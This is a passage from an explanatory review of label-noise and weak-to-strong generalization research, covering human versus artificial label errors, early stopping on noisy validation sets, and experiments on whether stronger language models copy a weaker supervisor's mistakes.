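|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three workers | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
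| One worker's label per image (average of three sets) | 17.7% | 85.5% | 91.0% |
| A wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

The middle row is the most useful because it resembles an ordinary data set, with one label per image. If we treat the workers as the supervisor, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is about 0.82 when the mistakes are artificial but only about 0.30 when they are human. These figures are approximate because they compare workers on the training images with students on the test images. With majority votes, the student trained on human mistakes is less accurate than the labels it was trained on.

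Wei and colleagues also tracked how many images each network had memorized, counting an image as memorized when the network gave some category a probability above 95%. The networks memorized more easily with the human labels than with the artificial copies. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the images people mislabel, which tend to be misleading or ambiguous.

Liu and colleagues' explanation of early learning helps show why this matters. Wrong labels scattered at random pull the weights in many directions and mostly cancel out. But if workers tend to label small, rounded trucks as cars, those labels all pull in the same direction, and the network can learn "small, rounded trucks are cars" much as it would learn a true fact about trucks. In the theory of early stopping, this puts the error in a component that the network learns sooner. Experiments with random errors will therefore make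 early stopping look safer than it is.

### How much of the early-stopping case survives

The human labels weaken the case for early stopping but don't refute it. Wei and colleagues compared human mistakes with artificial ones, and a network could learn human mistakes faster than random ones but still more slowly than correct labels. Their results suggest that this often happens. They tried Liu and colleagues' method, which works only if the student's early answers are better than its labels. On one of the single-worker sets, it raised accuracy from 85.0% to 91.5%, and it did slightly better on the human mistakes than on the artificial copies.

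These workers' labels were also a fairly mild test, because many of the errors were slips that another worker wouldn't repeat. The workers spent about five seconds on each tiny photograph, and a majority vote removed half of their errors. If a labeller has learned something false and applies it every time, far more of the errors will be consistent.

The results on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, are harder to interpret. Each image had a label from one worker, and 40% of these labels were wrong. In at least three categories (pine trees, shrews and streetcars), the workers' most common label was wrong, so a wrong label was probably the most likely answer for some of these images. Ordinary training reached 55.5% accuracy with the human labels and 56.7% with the artificial copy, a difference small enough to be chance. The difference may be small because human mistakes depended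 significantly on the image in only about half of the categories. The ground truth is also less clear. Workers often wrote "man" for photographs of a man holding a flatfish, which counts as an error because the official label is "flatfish".

A common way to use early learning is to discard the examples with the highest loss, assuming that their labels are probably wrong. *ChronoSelect* (2025) calls this idea a cornerstone of a vast number of algorithms for noisy labels. But if the student has already learned a human mistake, the wrong label has a low loss and stays in the data. And since people err most on difficult images, a correct label on a difficult image can have a high loss and be discarded. Zhu, Liu and Liu (2020), in *A Second-Order Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise*, warn that dropping the noisiest examples can leave a student with a biased picture of the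 task, because the confusing examples are critical for accurate predictions.

Recent results with artificial noise are mixed on whether networks learn correct labels before wrong ones. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) supports the older account with a theory and experiments in which a network trained on flipped labels first learns the signal and then memorizes the noise. But *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports the reverse order. When small networks learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, their accuracy on the wrong labels rose before their accuracy on the correct ones. The difference in speed wasn't drastic, but the reversal appeared with three optimizers. It also appeared early in training on MNIST when every step used the whole training set.

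Small networks don't easily find the rule behind modular arithmetic, which may be why they could memorize labels before learning it. If so, "truth first" depends on the truth being simpler to learn, and it could fail for other difficult subjects. The MNIST result suggests that how a developer trains the network matters too. The researchers introduced the label errors themselves in both experiments, so neither result settles whether networks learn the truth before they learn human mistakes.

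Pretraining might help, because a network that already has good features has less to learn from the labels. Liu and colleagues tested their method on Clothing1M, a million pictures from shopping websites with labels generated from the surrounding text, of which an estimated 38.5% are wrong. Their method raised the accuracy of a network pretrained on ImageNet from 69.1% to 72.9%, and a more elaborate version reached 74.8%. So the pretrained network's earlier answers probably still contained something worth preserving. But most of these images have no verified label, so we can't tell from this result how much of the truth the network learned before it learned the mistakes.

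### Choosing a stopping time without correct labels

Even if the student learns the truth first, the developer has to know when to stop training. The usual method is to hold back some examples as a validation set, check the student's accuracy on them after each pass through the training data, and stop when the accuracy no longer improves. If the developer has only the supervisor's labels, the validation set contains the supervisor's mistakes too.

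Toner and Storkey tested whether this works anyway. In their procedure, Noisy Early Stopping, training stops after ten passes without an improvement in agreement with the noisy validation labels, and the developer keeps the version of the network that agreed with them most. They compared it with the same procedure on correct validation labels, using six loss functions on ten data sets with artificial errors. The noisy version did as well or better in 93% of the combinations, allowing for variation between runs. It also beat training for the full period in 75% of them. For MNIST with evenly spread errors and log loss, stopping on either noisy or correct labels gave 88% accuracy, compared with 34% for training for the full period.

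A short calculation shows why it can work. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the labels are wrong at a rate e, and the student is wrong at a rate r, with the two kinds of mistake independent. The student disagrees with a label when exactly one of them is wrong, so

disagreement = r(1 − e) + (1 − r)e = e + (1 − 2e)r

If e is below one half, disagreement falls whenever r falls. Every improvement therefore looks smaller on the noisy validation set than it is, but the students' ranking is still correct. With ten categories and evenly spread errors, the multiplier is 1 − 10e/9. Toner and Storkey corrupted 36% of the MNIST labels, which gives a multiplier of 0.6. The network's agreement with the noisy labels followed this line almost exactly throughout training.

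When errors depend on the input, each group of inputs has its own multiplier, and the ranking can be wrong even if the noise is class-preserving. Suppose labellers sorting photographs into two categories are wrong about 5% of the clear ones and 45% of the blurry ones. The multipliers are 0.9 and 0.1, so the validation set gives nine times as much weight to clear photographs. If further training corrects the student's answers on 10 clear photographs but makes its correct answers on 50 blurry ones wrong, expected agreement rises by 9 on the clear photographs and falls by 5 on the blurry ones, a net gain of 4. The developer therefore keeps training, although the student now makes 40 more mistakes.

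The grader is wrong about 70% of the long proofs in the grading example, so their multiplier is −0.4 and the validation score rises when the student gets more of them wrong. Noisy Early Stopping would therefore select the supervisor model over a student that grades the proofs correctly.

Toner and Storkey saw the same limit in their experiments. On MNIST with errors concentrated in particular wrong categories, using noisy labels to decide when to stop training matched using correct ones until the error rate reached about 33%, where the noise was no longer class-preserving. Above that rate, the two immediately diverged. Toner and Storkey also warn that early stopping is unlikely to correct for a positive amount added to the numbers in both the training and validation sets. The appraiser who adds 20,000 for a swimming pool would introduce this kind of error.

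Below the limit, their method worked much better than they expected from their theory. One of their theorems guarantees the right choice when errors are evenly spread and the student's mistakes are uncorrelated with the labellers', but they point out that a student trained on those labels may well make correlated mistakes. Correlation is more likely when the labelling mistakes are human, because the same ambiguous images can mislead both the labeller and the student. All the errors in their experiments were artificial. The relabelled CIFAR-10 photographs would be a better test because they come with both the workers' labels and the correct ones.

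## Do language models copy a weaker supervisor's mistakes?

Most of the image classifiers in the label-noise experiments started from random weights, but a large language model has already learned from a huge amount of text before it is fine-tuned (trained further for a particular task). In December 2023, Burns and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning such a model on a weaker model's labels brings out what it has already learned or teaches it the weaker model's mistakes. Much of the later work uses their design.

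### The GPT-4 experiments

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. The first kind of task was answering yes-or-no questions, made from 22 language data sets, about subjects such as science, ethics and common sense. The second was finding the best next move in chess puzzles, and the third was reward modelling with ChatGPT's training data. In each case the supervisor trained on correct labels for half the data and then labelled the other half for the student.

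| Task | Passes through the labels | PGR with ordinary training | PGR as the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language questions | 2 | above 0.2 even for very wide gaps, often above 0.5 for the largest students | rises |
| Chess puzzles | 5 | near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to 0.4 or more for narrow gaps | falls |
| Reward modelling | 1 | usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | changes little |

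Student models beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing, but they did worst at reward modelling, the task closest to how developers train chatbots.

The figures for chess fall partly because of how PGR is calculated. A larger model trained on correct labels solves more puzzles, so the same gain in accuracy closes a smaller share of the gap. But some strong students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model with no puzzle training, which the calculation doesn't explain.

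### What unlimited labels should do

Burns and colleagues write that with infinite training data, fitting the weak labels should produce perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. This follows from the theorem about losses if the student can represent the supervisor and the supervisor makes no random errors. Their supervisors made no random errors. The label was the small model's own probability for the language questions and reward modelling, and the model's top move for chess, so the same input always got the same label and every mistake was predictable in principle.

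People are less consistent, and as the grading example showed, a student that doesn't copy its supervisor's random mistakes can keep a PGR above zero however many labels it gets. If all the mistakes are random and the correct label is still the most common one for every input, PGR should approach one as the student gets more labels.

The real students made only a few passes through limited data, so their results show how far they had moved towards imitating the supervisor when training stopped.

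### Signs of copying

One sign of copying is that the student agrees with the supervisor more often than the supervisor is right. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%. They can both be right on at most 70%, so they must give the same wrong answer on at least 10%, which is a third of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was consistently high, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, for all three kinds of task and all model sizes.

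Accuracy during training is better evidence of copying than agreement is, because the student might have got the same hard questions wrong anyway. When the student was only a little stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy typically rose throughout training. When it was much stronger, its accuracy often rose and then fell, and the fall began well before it had seen all the labels once. Memorizing individual examples can't easily explain a fall that early, since no example had come up twice. The student seems to have been learning the supervisor's habits, which made it less accurate on new questions.

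To measure the damage, Burns and colleagues stopped training at the point where accuracy on correct labels was highest, which a developer with only weak labels couldn't do. This raised PGR by about 0.05 for reward modelling. For the language questions it raised PGR by about 0.15 compared with the end of training, and by about 0.10 compared with stopping according to the weak labels. Stopping on the supervisor's own labels therefore captured only about a third of the available gain. Toner and Storkey had much better luck with this method on images, but their errors were artificial. (The highest point on a noisy curve slightly overstates the true peak, so the real gains may be a little smaller.)

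Burns and colleagues also tried a loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they differ from the labels. The student then agreed less with its supervisor, mainly because it repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. For the largest student and the smallest supervisor, median PGR on the language questions rose from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The supervisor's labels were the same in both cases, so the student must have been capable of better answers than it gave after ordinary training.

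A student that repeats its supervisor's mistakes may still compute the truth internally. On some of the language tasks, the researchers used correct labels to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe averaged 72% accuracy on the original models. On models fine-tuned on the weak labels, it averaged 78%, noticeably higher than the accuracy of those models' own answers. Models fully fine-tuned on correct labels reached 82%. So training on flawed labels made the truth easier to read from the models' activations, even though their answers still repeated some of the labels' errors.

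### Larger students copy fewer mistakes

Burns and colleagues found that larger students consistently agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones did. This counts against the simplest version of the copying view, because if capacity were all that mattered, larger students should fit the supervisor's labels more closely. The result partly restates that larger models know more, since disagreeing with a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question is the same as being right. The researchers suggest that the errors of smaller pretrained models may be hard for pretrained models to fit, at least with relatively little data.

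This is compatible with the finding that accuracy falls during training mostly when the gap between student and supervisor is wide. A much stronger student can rise further above its supervisor early on, so it has more accuracy to lose, and training ended before it had lost all of that lead.

EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, later found similar gains with openly available models. It used Qwen1.5 0.5B and the much larger Llama 3 8B, and observed consistent weak-to-strong generalization across 21 language data sets. Most of its attempts to improve on ordinary training failed, including several modified losses and probes. Only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of helping consistently.

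Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, separated copying the supervisor's mistakes from failing because the questions are hard. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion weights with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each pair on 15 of the language tasks. They then looked at questions that the supervisor got wrong but a copy of the student trained on correct labels got right. The student trained on weak labels answered 71.9% of these correctly. On the other 28.1%, it made the same mistake as the supervisor, even though the questions were within its abilities.

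When the supervisor was right and the copy was wrong, the student agreed with the supervisor on 42.2% of questions. It agreed on only 28% when the supervisor was wrong, so it did better than blind copying. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different questions.

The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% before training to 82.5% after. The supervisors averaged 79.2% and the copies trained on correct labels 86.3%, so PGR was about 0.46. Goel and colleagues used the confidence loss, so ordinary training would probably have led to more copying. They also report that students reverted to the answers they would have given before training more often on new questions than on the training questions. This fits a student that has partly memorized its supervisor's answers and only partly learned to predict them.

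Judging chatbot responses is still difficult with newer models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a post from Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B to supervise Qwen3-4B on a set of human preferences. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. A team of AI agents then searched for better methods and reached 0.97 within five days.

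One of the agents' methods, a hidden-variable model that starts from the original student's judgement of each example, reached a PGR of 0.78. The student evidently had most of what it needed to avoid its supervisor's mistakes. But the agents could submit unlimited attempts to a program that returned the PGR, so correct labels guided their choice of method. When the researchers tried the hidden-variable method on Claude Sonnet 4.0, using Anthropic's production training, the improvement was only 0.5 points, within the noise.

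### Easy mistakes and hard ones

Burns and colleagues suspected that how much students copy a supervisor's mistakes depends on how easy the mistakes are to imitate, so they built a test where they could control this. They ran science questions through a mid-sized language model and recorded the list of numbers it computed for each one. The supervisors were linear classifiers that saw only the first part of each list, while the students saw that part and more. A student could therefore reproduce its supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra numbers. Each supervisor trained on 10,000 correct labels and then labelled 13,000 more questions.

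The students barely improved on these supervisors, and agreed with them much more often than the supervisors were right. Agreement was below 100%, probably because the data were finite and training included a light penalty on large weights.

The researchers then replaced the supervisors' labels with correct ones and flipped enough of them at random to match the supervisors' accuracy. This time the students became substantially more accurate than their labels. The researchers also tested a mixture of systematic and random errors by adding random errors to the labels of a supervisor that saw 300 numbers per question. A student that saw the whole list ended up about as accurate as the supervisor's original labels. So it removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the theorem predicts for a student with enough data.

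They saw the same dependence when they fine-tuned whole models. They made several sets of labels with a small model's error rate but put the errors in different places, such as on the longest questions. PGR varied widely between these sets. Students fitted the errors on long questions much faster than they fitted a small model's errors, which leaves less time to stop training before the errors reduce accuracy. With random errors, accuracy often improved throughout training. *Accuracy Is Not Value* gives a theoretical example with two worlds in which the supervisor's average squared error is 5. The student's error is 3 in one world and 6 in the other, depending on whether the student can represent the larger part of the supervisor's error.

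In their most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every question that gave the supervisor's answer and asked what the student thought. The student could now predict the label just by reading it. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original questions to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to about 0.05 with the confidence loss. The students had the same knowledge from pretraining as before, so knowing the subject doesn't do much to keep a student from copying the supervisor's mistakes once predicting the supervisor becomes trivial.

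A mistake with a short description isn't always easy to learn, however. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training Llama, Phi and Qwen models to reproduce systematic misconceptions that a tutor might meet in a classroom. Without examples of the intermediate steps, the models reproduced the misconceptions less than 30% of the time, even after 1,600 training examples. This is a problem for the argument that raters' errors are easy to learn because they are short to describe. A rule such as "subtract the smaller digit from the larger" is short, but a model trained only on final answers has to infer which faulty procedure produced them.

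Training that included the steps worked better, which suggests that supervisors who write out their reasoning may pass on their misconceptions more easily than those who only mark answers right or wrong. A model that learned one misconception from the steps became worse at solving problems correctly. A model that learned many at once kept its accuracy, so it could apparently predict people's mistakes without adopting them.

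### More labels and longer training

The closest thing to a test of unlimited data comes from distillation, where a student learns to reproduce a teacher model's probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word). *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports experiments with 8 billion to 512 billion tokens. A student larger than its teacher could outperform it only when data was limited. With enough tokens, the student's log loss rose again until it matched the teacher's. The paper attributes this to the larger student's ability to represent the teacher's function, as the theorem suggests.

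This supports the prediction, but for a different kind of training. The student received a full set of probabilities for every token, which carries much more information about the teacher than a yes-or-no label. Even the smallest run used 160,000 times as many tokens as Burns and colleagues had chess labels. No published study appears to have scaled task labels from a weak supervisor, or from humans, far enough to see whether PGR falls to zero.

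More data needn't make the student imitate the supervisor perfectly if something keeps it from fitting the labels fully. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, study random-feature models trained with a penalty on large weights. In some regimes, the student's error falls faster than the supervisor's as the data grow. Even when the supervisor's error doesn't fall at all, the student's can fall at the best rate that any method could guarantee.

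It is less clear that such a penalty helps a real language model. Burns and colleagues tried stronger penalties on the weights and two other common ways of limiting what a student can learn, but found no significant improvement. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) instead recommends avoiding excessive training, based on error bounds and experiments with language models.

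A developer could also remove doubtful labels. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) proposes dropping examples on which the weak model answers inconsistently, and shows that the remaining labels are more accurate. This would not remove the forager's labels for death caps, because he labels them the same way every time. Burns and colleagues kept only the labels their supervisors were most confident about, and found that this helped only when label accuracy was very low, around 60%.

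Copying doesn't always increase steadily with training. *ErrOPD* (2026) describes teachers trained to break off a list after the seventh item at a chosen rate. The students learned by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes text and trains on the teacher's probabilities for each token. With a teacher that made this mistake 48% of the time, students that minimized the usual form of the Kullback-Leibler divergence made it on 76% of samples after 28 training steps and on 25% after 42. However, a program could read almost none of their output at step 28, so the 76% probably reflects a general breakdown. By step 42, it could read about 95%. A single measurement partway through training could have badly misrepresented how much the students had copied.

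### Mistakes that both models already share

A student model may share some of its supervisor's mistakes before training starts. Goel and colleagues measure this overlap by how much more often two models agree than expected from their accuracies alone. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 68% if their mistakes were independent. If they actually agree on 84%, which is halfway from 68% to 100%, their similarity score is 0.5.

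Students gained less from training when they were more similar to their supervisors. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, although it shrank to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. This makes sense because a supervisor with different weaknesses correctly labels some questions that the student would get wrong, and the student can avoid copying some of the supervisor's other mistakes. When both models make the same mistake, training on the label reinforces it. The confidence loss would make this worse, since it rewards the student for keeping its own answer.

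Goel and colleagues also compared 130 language models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often if they are individually accurate, or if they share a developer or an architecture. More accurate models may make similar mistakes partly because some wrong answers are closer to correct, and better models may be more likely to choose those.

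Shared mistakes also limit what a developer can gain by averaging several AI supervisors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. Part of that correlation isn't a shared bias, because any group of well-informed forecasters will be wrong together about a surprising event. Even so, a developer gains far less from averaging three such models than from averaging three independent ones.

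### From small models to human supervisors

Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic about how well people can supervise future models. Their students had learned to predict human text and had no particular reason to develop features for predicting a small language model's errors. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. If so, the trend they found could reverse, because a more capable student would find its supervisor's mistakes easier to predict. Their test that included the supervisor's answer in the question shows how little a student might then improve on its supervisor.

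"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also raises the concern that the students might have seen people answer similar questions during pretraining. In a test of this, AlexNet, an early image classifier, supervised linear classifiers built on two vision models that had learned from images without labels. PGR was 0.58 for one and 0.42 for the other. So a student can improve on its supervisor without having seen the answers in pretraining, but this test doesn't address the concern about imitating people.

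Burns and colleagues suggested testing the analogy by having third-grade children supervise the strongest models. The later language-model experiments described here still used smaller models or deliberately planted mistakes. The closest comparison with ordinary human labels remains the relabelled CIFAR-10 photographs, but the networks trained on them had learned far less than a language model has about their subject and the people who labelled it.
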